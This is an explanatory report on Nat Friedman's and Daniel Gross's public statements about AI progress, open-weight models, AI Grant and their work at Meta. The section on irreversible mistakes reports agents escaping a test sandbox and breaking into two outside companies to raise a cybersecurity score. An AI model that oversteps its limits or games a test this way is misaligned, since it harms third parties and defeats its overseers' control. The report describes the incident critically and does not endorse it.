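# Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's public views on AI progress, open source and safety

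## Who Friedman and Gross are and where they have stated their views

Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross are Silicon Valley executives and investors who backed AI start-ups together before both joined Meta. Friedman was chief executive of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, when it released Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Gross led AI work at Apple and later ran Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), whose stated aim is to build safe AI that is far more capable than people. They also founded AI Grant, which funds start-ups building AI products.

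Neither Friedman nor Gross has written a systematic account of where AI is going or what to do about it. They have given their opinions in interviews, a few short web pages and programme announcements over several years, during which both changed jobs and the technology changed quickly.

### Friedman: open source, Microsoft, GitHub

Friedman's background is in open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and share. In Stripe's on-stage interview *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company, introduced Friedman as one of the creators of GNOME, a desktop interface for the Linux operating system. Friedman later started and sold two companies, Ximian and Xamarin. Microsoft bought Xamarin, which made tools for building mobile apps, in 2016.

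Friedman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that he had expected to last about a year at Microsoft. In his first week, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked him what the company should do, and he said it should buy GitHub. Nadella liked the idea but was not sure Microsoft could get away with it. About a year later, Friedman argued for the purchase in a memo. He wrote that developers had begun to decide which software their employers bought, and that a whole generation of them felt no attachment to Microsoft. More of that generation were on GitHub than anywhere else, and he argued that they would consider Microsoft's other products if it just ran the site competently.

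Friedman ran GitHub from 2018 to 2021. Many programmers expected Microsoft to ruin it, and he says he was "really paranoid" about their opinion. On his first morning he showed the heads of engineering and product a list of complaints that users had been voting on for years, and asked them to fix one by the end of the day. He wanted another fix every day for the next 100 days. The fixes were small, and he wanted them partly to find out quickly which teams were good and which parts of the code had problems.

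Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came out of the same period. GitHub opened it to outside users as a technical preview in June 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. Collison called it the first AI product to succeed in a mass market, and his brother John said it was ahead of ChatGPT "by quite a few years", which overstates the gap. Collison dated the launch to 2020, and Friedman agreed but added that he was not sure. Copilot gave Friedman experience of putting a language model into a product that people used at work, which few commentators had in 2022.

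### Gross: search, Apple, SSI

Gross started Greplin, later called Cue, in 2010. Collison described it as a kind of AI search engine and one of Stripe's first customers. Gross then went to Apple, though descriptions of his job there differ. Collison said Gross started the AI team, while Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called him the former head of machine learning.

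Gross describes his role at Apple more exactly in Stratechery's *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (2024). He was the "directly responsible individual" for a yearly project named OS Intelligence, which covered machine-learning work across the company. Apple treated it as a "tent pole", one of six or seven things it would really care about that year, though it ranked below the most urgent projects. He worked in one executive's division and directed people in another's. In his first months there, Apple pulled his team's work shortly before the public presentation because it was not good enough.

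That history helps explain why Gross often bases his arguments on hardware. When asked in June 2024 whether Apple could run useful AI on its own devices, he noted that a person at rest uses perhaps 100 watts and a MacBook 80. He saw no physical reason why a model on a laptop couldn't handle most everyday tasks. That same month he started SSI with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and he ran it until he left for Meta.

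### Investing together, then Meta

Friedman and Gross's investment firm, NFDG, is named after their initials. Asked in April 2026 how many start-ups they had invested in, Gross said "hundred plus". In 2023 they put up prize money for the Vesuvius Challenge, an open competition to use X-ray scans and machine learning to read Roman scrolls turned to charcoal by the eruption of Vesuvius. Patel asked why they had not given a grant to the university lab already working on the scrolls. Friedman answered that there were many possible ways to solve the problem and that a contest would get many people trying them at once. He thinks about access to AI models in much the same way.

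Meta recruited both in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the hires as part of a drive in which Meta also bought 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and brought in its co-founder, Alexandr Wang. Friedman had spent the previous year on a Meta advisory group. According to ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever had turned him down. Zuckerberg then reportedly arranged to buy 49 per cent of NFDG to bring in its two founders.

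The best evidence for Friedman's position is an internal memo, obtained by Fortune (2025), in which Zuckerberg wrote that Friedman would join Wang in leading a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and would head its work on AI products and applied research. The best evidence for Gross's position is his own account. On 30 April 2026 he told the Collisons that he and Friedman both worked at Meta, and that his own responsibilities included "Meta's compute strategy" (compute is the processors and data centres that AI runs on).

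Reports from November 2026 do not mention either man leaving Meta. EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026) describes Gross as technical leader of Meta Compute, an initiative he heads with Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick. Friedman has been working on Muse, Meta's personal agent, an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps. Muse's product head, Mona Sarantakos, said on a podcast that month that Friedman was part of the team, then corrected herself to say he was the team, and that he had been deeply involved throughout. The Chinese outlet 人人都是产品经理 published her remarks in translation in *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026).

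### The record

The public evidence for their views comes down to a handful of documents:

- Friedman's personal website, with a short page of beliefs that are his alone. The page existed by March 2023, when Patel gave about twenty minutes of the interview to it.
- Patel's interview of March 2023, with Friedman alone. It runs through the scrolls, GitHub and Copilot. The chapter on open source in AI, from which much of what Friedman thinks on the subject has to come, lasts less than three minutes.
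- Seven joint interviews with Thompson for Stratechery, in October and December 2022, March, August and December 2023, and February and June 2024. The transcripts mark each answer with the speaker's initials.
- AI Grant's web pages, which are joint, and whose purpose is to attract applicants.
- SSI's founding note of June 2024. Gross put his name to it with his co-founders, and Friedman had no part in it.
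- The Stripe conversation, also joint. Collison called the day the 120th of 2026, which makes it 30 April.

Friedman and Gross do not always agree, even in their joint interviews, so a forecast credited to both may belong to only one of them. In June 2024, Gross argued for models that run on a phone or laptop. Friedman also expected such models to improve, but he pointed out that just keeping a small one in a phone's memory uses a lot of energy, and that there were good reasons for now to send even moderate tasks to a data centre.

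The Stripe transcript puts a story under John Collison's name that is almost certainly Friedman's. The speaker bought a second-hand facial skin scanner on eBay, found that the software would not run, and got Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to write a replacement for about a hundred dollars. Friedman had just been praising eBay when Patrick Collison asked what he had last bought there, and towards the end Gross jokes about "Nat" buying a dermatology camera on the site. A second transcript, *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross in conversation with John and Patrick Collison* (2026), has the story under Friedman's name.

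This matters because the story ends with Friedman's prediction that hardware will stop being independent and become a set of peripherals for its owner's AI. But the second transcript also has an error, since at one point it has Friedman inviting himself to talk about his own AI agent. Where the two transcripts disagree and the context doesn't settle it, Stripe's is safer to rely on.

Some of Friedman's recent thinking is known only through colleagues. Wang told the podcaster David Senra in October 2026 that Friedman had helped to write Zuckerberg's memo on "personal superintelligence", according to the translation in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). But the memo went out under Zuckerberg's name, and nobody has said which parts Friedman wrote or agreed with. 字母榜's *汪滔交底* (2026), another Chinese account of the same interview, mentions two internal memos that Friedman wrote about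 personal agents in February 2026, "The Claw is the Law" and "Trust is a Must". The "claw" is OpenClaw, an agent that hobbyists took up that winter. The titles suggest that Friedman is enthusiastic about personal agents but thinks they must be trustworthy, though titles alone are weak evidence of his views.

### Money and jobs at stake

Both men had something to gain or lose from most of what they discussed. In June 2024, Thompson warned his readers that the pair might be invested in companies that came up. He does not usually interview investors. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he explained that he worried about venture capitalists "talking their book" (praising what they own), but that he had relaxed about this when the subject was AI, and he gave Friedman and Gross as his example.

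In the same June 2024 interview, Friedman predicted that the price of using AI models would keep falling by 90 per cent a year and that no model maker would have the power to keep it up. He called this great news for companies building applications, which AI Grant exists to fund. He may well have been right, and he may have invested in such companies because he already believed it, but a listener could not have told from his words alone whether this was a forecast or a sales pitch.

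Their interest is more direct at Meta. Friedman told the Collisons in April 2026 that there was a race to ship a personal agent as powerful as the hobbyists' version and safe enough for ordinary people. His group had by then shown Meta's board a prototype of Muse, according to 字母榜, and Meta released the product later that year. Gross put worldwide capital spending on computing at just under 1 per cent of global GDP. Meta, his employer, accounts for a fair share of that. It expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 and cites AI as a main reason.

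Their statements against their own interest therefore deserve extra weight. While he was helping to build a consumer agent, for example, Friedman told the Stripe audience that he thought such agents were "quite unsafe".

### Terms

People in the field call a model "open-source" when others may download, run and modify it. Many of these models are, strictly speaking, "open-weight", meaning that the maker releases the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) but withholds the training data or the code. The difference matters for someone with Friedman's history, because a programmer can read GNOME's source line by line to see why it does what it does, but nobody can read a file of weights that way.

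A model's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Friedman used the word this way when he said that most people he knows run coding agents with the permission checks off, and so are "counting on the model's agentic alignment". Without those checks, little besides the model's own tendencies stops it from running a destructive command.

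Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. In June 2024 Friedman described a field divided over what was holding progress back. "Scaling purists" wanted more computing power, others thought the field lacked new algorithms and the researchers to find them, and still others thought good data was running out.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, but few speakers use it that strictly. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2025 memo that it was "coming into sight" and promised everyone a personal one, which sounds more like a very good assistant. Gross used the word even more loosely in April 2026, when he compared China at the time it joined the World Trade Organization to a superintelligence newly connected to the world economy. He meant that China could make things at a structurally lower cost than the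 West.

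## Why they expect rapid progress and why Friedman values speed

Friedman's list of beliefs is about technology and work in general and does not mention AI. The steps of an argument for speed are spread through the list, and readers have to connect them.

Friedman believes people have a right, and "maybe" a moral duty, to reshape the universe to their preferences. Technology, which he equates with knowledge, lets them do it, so anything that produces knowledge faster is good. He thinks working fast helps because people "make contact with reality more frequently" and so learn more in the same time. It also makes them drop whatever doesn't matter.

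Other items on the list help explain why he trusts trial over planning. He thinks people know less than they suppose and many accepted beliefs are wrong. He doesn't see the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the experiments, as an aberration. If he is right, testing an idea quickly is usually more useful than planning further.

He also calls the efficient market hypothesis a lie. In economics this is the idea that prices already reflect the available information, but Friedman uses it more broadly, for the assumption that if something is worth doing, someone must already be doing it. He told Patel that he had asked traders at a successful hedge fund what would happen if their best trader spent ten minutes a month describing 30-day-old strategies. They said profits would fall by about 80 per cent. Friedman took this as strong evidence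 that the world is inefficient, since a couple of hours of talk a year could be worth so much. But a defender of the hypothesis would expect roughly the same result, because a strategy should stop making money once others hear about it.

Friedman's argument depends most on the moral claim at the start, which he doesn't defend. "Our preferences" suggests that people want the same things, but they often don't, especially when a technology might replace their jobs.

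### The ceiling and the floor

Friedman also advises that "you should probably work on raising the ceiling, not the floor", by which he means improving the best that anyone has rather than setting out to help the people who have least. His example is the internet in Africa. Rich technology companies and American universities tried to bring it there with satellites, balloons, high-altitude drones, mesh networks and laptops, but most fell well short of their hopes. Africans got the internet through mobile phones instead. Early mobile phones were bulky and cost about $10,000, and their buyers were not thinking about Africa. Manufacturers then learned to make phones cheaply enough to sell hundreds of millions of them there.

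He told Patel that he wrote "probably" for a reason. Some people set out to make sure nobody would die of smallpox or guinea worm again, and he counts both campaigns as successes. The difference may be that phone companies had a financial reason to look for poorer customers as their costs fell, while nobody was going to get rich by ridding villages of guinea worm.

AI prices have so far followed the same pattern as phone prices. According to TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI predictions scored two years later* (2026), output of GPT-4's quality cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022 and $0.04 by December 2025. The first date can't be quite right, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Taken at face value, the figures show a 500-fold fall in three years, or about 87 per cent a year. That is close to the 90 per cent Friedman predicted in June 2024, though half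 of the period had already passed by then.

### What Friedman forecast in March 2023

When Patel asked which part of the AI story was too optimistic, Friedman answered that the field was "definitely" seeing diminishing returns from scale. He guessed that GPT-4, which he had been using before its release, had cost 100 times as much to train as GPT-3. It was clearly not 100 times as capable, and he would have been surprised if it was worth 100 times as much. He warned that growth that looks exponential can start to flatten before anyone notices. But he was arguing against his own position, and he reminded Patel that he was very bullish.

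He was optimistic because of two "overhangs", meaning existing resources that nobody had yet put to full use. The first was computing power. He thought the biggest models were trained on perhaps 10,000 graphics processors, when the world had millions. The second was technique. Good ideas were arriving faster than researchers could combine them, and he thought some labs might have methods that made training 50 to 200 per cent more efficient.

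He was right about diminishing returns in a narrow sense. Researchers had known for years that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls by less with each extra dollar. In the simplest version of these scaling laws, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, so multiplying C by 100 cuts the loss by only about a fifth. But nobody has an agreed way to convert that reduction into a multiple of "capability", so the comparison with cost doesn't help much in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

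Progress did not level off. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. They found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That is a gain from technique, the second of Friedman's overhangs. His point about scale may still be right, but it was a mistake to take it as a reason to expect slower progress.

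His forecast for programming was bolder. He told Patel that Copilot had written a little over 20 per cent of its users' code at launch and was by then writing more than half. "I don't see any reason why that won't be 95%," he said, without giving a date. He thought cheaper code might lead to more software written for a single purpose or company.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for additions, but that he no longer wrote any. His comment appears in *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of an open letter's signatures and remarks. Most programmers don't work at AI labs, however, and the amount of code AI writes doesn't show how good it is. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers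 would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. Still, the forecast looks much less bold than it did in 2023.

Friedman also proposed a better test than the usual benchmarks: the share of jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, that a model could do by itself. He guessed that the share was extremely low for GPT-4 and said it would grow. Researchers have since built a similar test, the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge whether a client would accept an AI agent's work on a freelance project. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8.33 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. An automated judge had scored both models at more than twice those figures, which is a good reason to keep using human judges.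 The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a best result of 16 per cent, eight months after the initial 2.5 per cent result.

So the growth he predicted has come, and quickly, though in that test AI agents still failed at about five jobs in six.

### "The slow part"

By April 2026 Friedman had a different reason to expect rapid progress, which was that AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers. Patrick Collison had jokingly declared it day 120 of the singularity, the point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can forecast what follows. Friedman agreed that it felt that way and said "this is the slow part". According to Stripe's transcript, he argued that improving a model still takes a lot of human effort. Researchers have to make decisions, run experiments and meet with each other, and they make mistakes and need sleep. He said the main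 project at every AI lab was to "remove humans from the loop". In his account, AI systems would start by doing what researchers do now, without sleeping, and the labs could then run as many of them as a data centre would hold.

He compared this to automation in any other industry. Unlike other products, AI can help make the next version of itself, so he expected progress to accelerate. He allowed that progress might be slower than people thought, but said that even the pessimists in the field were talking about 15 or 20 years.

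There is early evidence for the mechanism. SiliconANGLE reported that GPT-5.5 had helped tune the cluster of processors it ran on, and that one of the model's changes made it produce text more than 20 per cent faster. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in the same set of comments as Cloud that models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. He was not sure "if or where it tops out".

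It is harder to say how much faster this makes the researchers. METR (2026) gathered two self-reported estimates: about fourfold for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and about twofold from a METR study. Both came with strong warnings. People are poor judges of their own speed, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that AI models of early 2025 had slowed experienced open-source programmers down, though later models did speed developers up. Anthropic also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, this meant each researcher was getting more than twice as much done.

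Friedman's argument also assumes that human effort is what limits progress. If human work takes half of the time between one model and the next, and running experiments on computers takes the other half, automating all of the human work would only double the pace. Going faster would require the automated researchers to learn from fewer or smaller experiments. They may well do so, but Friedman did not say why they would.

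He also described a limit to the Collisons. "The models are what they eat," he said, and in many fields nobody has yet built the data or practice tasks a model would need. When John Collison asked why AI was still unreliable at company finance, Gross answered that checking its work soon becomes the bottleneck, because nobody can run a budget a million times to see which version was right. Friedman thought good practice tasks for finance were possible but hard to make. He predicted that agents would master more fields over the following year because people had built such tasks, which means people will still be needed for a while.

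### Gross: cheap goods and stubborn jobs

Gross also expects AI to change a great deal, but he talks more about prices than about research. In April 2026 he wondered whether the singularity would push prices up or down. He thought China's entry into the World Trade Organization was a better guide than the billions and trillions that people in San Francisco talk about, which suggest higher prices. After China joined, its output rose enormously, and consumers elsewhere could buy far more for their money. His example was someone watching the Stripe event live on a $200 phone with a $10-a-month data plan, which he guessed would have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to provide before China's rise.

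John Collison objected that an average hides large differences. Televisions have become cheap while education and healthcare have become more expensive, partly because of the Baumol effect. When wages rise in productive industries, other employers have to pay more to keep their staff, even if they produce no more than before. Gross answered "maybe". He hoped that talented people who now go into software would move into neglected industries such as manufacturing and make them more productive. But he agreed with Patrick Collison that nobody yet knew even whether prices would rise or fall.

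The comparison with China is useful on prices, but it describes trade from the shopper's point of view. Factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports also bought cheaper televisions, and many of them would not have thought the lower prices made up for the lost work.

Patrick Collison asked Gross how many people Google would employ in three years if it had 100 today. Gross said his error bars were very large, but a big company might keep the same number of people and do much more with them. He said that estate agents in America, who took about 6 per cent of the price of a house, are still there and their industry has grown, even though anyone could have predicted their end when the internet arrived. He thinks large companies are full of similar work in sales and marketing, where customers want a person to guide them.

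One job that survived is weak evidence, since travel agents faced the same prediction and many of their jobs did disappear. But Gross was using the example to argue for doubt, and he said that anyone with "total conviction" about what happens next "ought to get themselves checked". His doubt is slightly at odds with what Friedman had just told the same audience, that AI progress was probably "as slow as it will ever be".

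Gross took a similar approach in "AGI Trades", an essay he published on 14 January 2024. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The hosts of TBPN read out his introduction and many of his questions in *Daniel Gross' AGI predictions, SpaceX IPO news* (2026). Gross wrote that GPT-4 could write software like a clever MIT student but could not plan simple tasks as a junior assistant could. He asked readers to suppose that progress continued, that GPT-5 could accept a task, work on it for a while and return the results, and that everyone could hire a thousand such agents. He then asked who would make money, whether copper was too cheap, which parts of a data centre would be hardest to produce in ten times the quantity, and whether a software engineer could become a machinist.

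The hosts were impressed, and the supposition about agents came true. Copper rose from $3.75 a pound to a record $6.61, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI runs on, gained about $3.2 trillion in market value. But the essay's questions can't be proved wrong, and it is easy to score them generously two years later. The essay is better evidence of how Gross thinks than of how well he predicts. He assumes that AI will keep improving and looks for whatever will then be scarce.

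Gross and Friedman have also invested on the expectation of rapid progress. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel named them, along with Patrick and John Collison, as anchor investors in a firm that Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was starting to invest around the arrival of AGI. Their shared investment may help explain why nobody on the Stripe stage argued that progress would be slow.

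### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The main objection to Friedman's view of speed is that learning by fast trial works only if people can recover from the errors. His best examples meet that condition. If one of GitHub's daily fixes was bad, the company could reverse it the next morning. In 2023 he told Patel that he preferred "high variance outcomes", either excellent or disastrous, because after a disaster "you can start over".

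Friedman was talking about management, and about letting people with good judgement make decisions without a committee. The line in his list that "the downsides are worth it" follows a passage on the same subject, so it would be unfair to read either as a policy on AI. He also acknowledges that some things should move slowly. In April 2026 he gave a company's database as an example, although he then joked that GitHub's should perhaps have moved faster. But his list begins with a statement about the whole universe, and he makes no exception in it for permanent mistakes.

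A case from July 2026 shows both sides. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the pace of development might have to slow so that society had time to adapt. An admirer of Friedman could call this contact with reality, because something went wrong and people learned from it. But the attacked companies had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and a more capable system might have done irreparable damage.

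Friedman values short cycles because people learn from each one. He told the Collisons that the best measure of a team's health is how long it takes to go from an idea to a shipped product, then to users' reactions and a better idea. Yet he also expects the labs to take people out of the cycle by which AI improves, which is hard to reconcile with his reason for valuing speed. The cycles would get even shorter, but the AI systems would do most of the learning, and the people responsible for them might find out about a mistake several versions too late.

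Delay also does harm. If AI can find treatments for diseases, people will die waiting for them, and a lab that stops building may learn less about how advanced systems fail. This is a good argument against stopping, but a weaker one against waiting long enough between versions to read the results.

### The calls for pacing

Many people who work in AI now want the option to slow down. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, rests on much the same forecast that Friedman gave in April. Its signatories see a real risk that automated research will speed up AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They say that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop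 the tools for pacing automated AI development, though they do not ask for a slowdown now.

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed, and Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 by 2 August. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Sutskever, who co-founded SSI with Gross; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, who wrote that AI was advancing at a rate "our society might not be ready for".

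Some signed with reservations. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought a badly prepared slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted someone to prepare it properly. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. Friedman similarly prefers to have many people build and use models.

In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for more, calling on the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They want the labs to work together until progress on alignment and safety has clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

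Neither Friedman nor Gross is among the 867 people named in akrolsmir's copy of the letter's first-day signatures. Another 267 people had signed anonymously and more signed later, so the two men's absence doesn't prove that they refused to sign. Their conversation with the Collisons was three months before the letter, and it is unclear whether either man has since responded to the letter or to the lawmakers.

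## Friedman's case for open models and what AI Grant funded

Friedman has favored having many people build and use AI models since at least March 2023, when Patel asked him whether, after a life in open source, he was happy with how AI had turned out. Friedman said his opinion had been changing and he was increasingly worried about safety, meaning misuse or something like an industrial accident. He was not particularly concerned about the short term and didn't know what to do about the long term. But he thought it was "probably better on the whole" for more people to tinker with the models, "at least in their current state".

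So he was endorsing wide access to the models of early 2023. He didn't say what model capabilities would change his mind.

### What tinkerers find out

Friedman's argument starts from the premise that a lab can train a model without knowing what it is good for, and that the only way to learn is to try things. He thought OpenAI had expected GPT-4 to be its big announcement and was surprised when ChatGPT took off first. Friedman had early access to GPT-4 but couldn't say what it could do that older models couldn't. Someone had told him only the night before the interview that it was much better at Korean and Japanese. If people discover uses by trying things, giving more people access will lead to more discoveries.

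His own best evidence is the history of Copilot, as he told it to Patel. GitHub's engineers first used GPT-3 to build a chatbot that answered programming questions. It gave a wonderful answer about a quarter of the time and a useless one the rest. Next they had the model write several versions of a whole function, but reading three blocks of code to choose one was tiring. After four or five months they settled on grey text that appears at the cursor and completes a line or a block, depending on where the cursor is. More than 60 per cent of the people who installed that version were still using it 30 days later.

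But GPT-3 and the model behind ChatGPT were closed. Both stories are good reasons to let many people use a model, and a company can do that without releasing the weights.

Some kinds of tinkering need the weights and can't be done through a website, and Friedman had an example from that same weekend. A programmer named Georgi Gerganov had got Meta's LLaMA model running on an Apple laptop by storing each weight in four bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory at the more usual 16 bits per weight, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. Friedman had it running on his own laptop and thought it was almost as good as GPT-3. Meta had meant LLaMA for approved researchers, though, and the weights were publicly available only because somebody had leaked them.

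Tinkerers also find harmful uses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who finds one, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Friedman's phrase about the "current state" of the models matters most here, because his argument for open models is strongest while the worst use anyone could find is still fairly mild.

### Stallman and the sound driver

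Patel also raised the ethical case for free software, which is most associated with Richard Stallman, the movement's founder. Stallman holds that users should be free to read, change and copy the programs they run, and that this matters more than whether openness produces good code. Friedman replied that Stallman wants this, but maybe not everyone else does. He said people really want freedom from having to configure a graphics card or a sound driver. He allowed that freedom is very valuable in some places, but didn't name any.

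Stallman could fairly answer that he was never describing demand. People who never read source code still benefit when others can read it and warn them about problems. But the exchange makes it clearer that Friedman's reasons for supporting open models are practical, so they would weaken if closed models served tinkerers just as well. GitHub, which he ran for three years, is closed software that hosts other people's open software.

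Friedman told Patel that open source does well in infrastructure, such as operating systems, but tends to do badly in applications that need one person's taste. He blamed governance, since contributors to a free project feel entitled to influence its direction. Dylan Field, who runs the design company Figma, had given him a different explanation, that open source has too few designers.

### Why he expected many makers

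Patel asked whether the field would end up as an oligopoly, like Uber and Lyft. Friedman thought wide proliferation was more likely. He said models are "not that hard to train" and that the best practices would fit on a couple of sheets of paper. He added that the data came mostly from the public internet, and that the hardware was mostly a commodity, thanks to video games, and was improving quickly.

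Trade secrets could have undermined this. Friedman expected them to become more valuable, so he had asked hedge-fund traders about theirs. The traders told him they could describe a strategy in public at little cost only once it was ten years old. He doubted that AI labs could keep anything secret for that long, because their researchers came from a culture of publishing, many of them lived together, and California lets employees leave for a competitor.

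As an example, he told Patel that a secret that improves training efficiency by 50 per cent is worth $50 million on a $100 million run. That is correct if the improvement halves the cost. If it means 50 per cent more output per dollar, the same run costs $100 million ÷ 1.5, or about $67 million, and the secret saves about $33 million. He also thought some labs might have gains of up to 200 per cent, which can only mean output per dollar, because a cost can't fall by more than 100 per cent. By that measure, saving $50 million on the run takes a 100 per cent improvement.

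By either measure, the saving grows with the size of the run. A lab that spends ten times as much also saves ten times as much, which gives it that much more reason to guard the secret and gives a rival of the same size that much more reason to hire someone who knows it.

The only counterforce he saw was the cost of training. If the best model costs a trillion dollars to train, very few organisations will have one. He wasn't confident that such a model would be much more valuable than one costing $100 billion, or that anyone would need to spend that much. A lab prepared to spend a trillion dollars could offer huge bounties for cheaper methods, and "some smart people are going to take those bounties". But the richest lab could also use those methods to train a stronger model for the same money, so cheaper training can give many more people access to a given level of ability without helping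 anyone catch the leader.

### The gap in 2026

Capable AI has certainly become more widely available. When Friedman had something close to GPT-3 on his laptop, GPT-3 was nearly three years old. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, described Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as among the most capable models anywhere. Comparing these two lags slightly overstates how much open models have caught up, because Friedman was talking about what would run on a laptop, not the best open model of the time.

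Strong open models did arrive, as he forecast, but his reasons for expecting them have held up less well. By April 2026 he was advising the Stripe audience to buy next year's computer now because prices would probably rise, which doesn't make computers sound like a commodity. He was also describing good training data as something that people have to work hard to make, which leaves only his point about secrets.

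One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Lichtenberg reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying an American model this way to build Kimi K3. If Kratsios is right, a closed lab paid for the original work and Moonshot copied it for less. Friedman did say that good ideas would be easy to copy. But open models that owe some of their strength to closed ones might not keep improving at the same rate if the closed labs slowed down.

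Turing Post introduced an interview in early 2026 by calling open models the main place where experimentation still happens, even though they trail the frontier. It added that most people, including people who support openness in principle, still rely on closed models for practical reasons. This largely fits Friedman's answer about Stallman, since nearly everyone except tinkerers wants a working product more than access to the weights.

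### AI Grant's gifts

Friedman and Gross had been funding tinkerers since 2017, when they founded AI Grant. In a 2018 *Show HN* post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, under the username danicgross, Gross called it a non-profit research lab and invited applications for its third round. Anyone online could apply, and winners would get $2,500 in cash and $20,000 of computing time from Google. When one reader complained that applicants were giving up their ideas, Gross answered that the money was "literally a gift" and that AI Grant took no rights in the work. His terms did not require the work to be open source.

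Other readers were annoyed to find a personality questionnaire and a 20-minute brain teaser at the end of the form. Gross said these were an experiment in finding scientists to support, that the current round didn't depend on them, and that he would warn people about them in future.

By then, he wrote, AI Grant had given more than $100,000 to 30 teams. That is over $3,300 per team, so the average earlier grant was larger than the $2,500 he was now offering. Thirty grants of $5,000, the smallest sum on AI Grant's later page for open-source work, would have totaled $150,000.

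The counts of these early grants don't agree. On its 2023 page, AI Grant claims both more than 30 grants since 2017 and grants to "36 individuals". On its open-source page, it lists 30 earlier projects, naming 40 people, and three newer projects. The 30 projects are presumably the 30 teams, and the three newer ones would make the total "more than 30". The figure of 36 doesn't match any of these counts and may be a miscount. The list may also be incomplete, since Gross already had 30 teams when he opened the third round, and that round's winners should have made it longer.

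The sums also differ. The 2023 page lists $10,000 to $100,000 for an open-source project, and the other page lists $5,000 to $50,000. AI Grant probably changed the offer.

Two of the three newer grants went to people making it easier to do what Friedman had done on his laptop. Gerganov's program for running models, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++, but most people who work on AI use Python. A developer known as abetlen got a grant for llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs run models through llama.cpp. It can also imitate OpenAI's service on the user's own machine, so programmers can switch an existing application to a local model with little rewriting.

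The other grant went to philpax for work on GGUF, a file format. To run a model, a program needs the weights, a description of how the layers fit together, and the rules for splitting text into tokens. GGUF keeps all of this in one file, usually with the weights already compressed. Someone can download that file and have a model running in minutes.

### The turn to products

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Friedman and Gross relaunched AI Grant to invest in companies. They argued on the AI Grant page that research had become abundant while work on products was only starting. They wanted what they called AI-native products, built around what a model can do. Their hunches included versions of Copilot for lawyers, sales staff and customer support, and they found it odd that so few people were trying. They told founders to expect the model to make mistakes and to design the product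 so that a mistake would do the user little harm. They thought big companies might not be the first to build a product if the idea looked like a toy or fell between the responsibilities of two vice-presidents.

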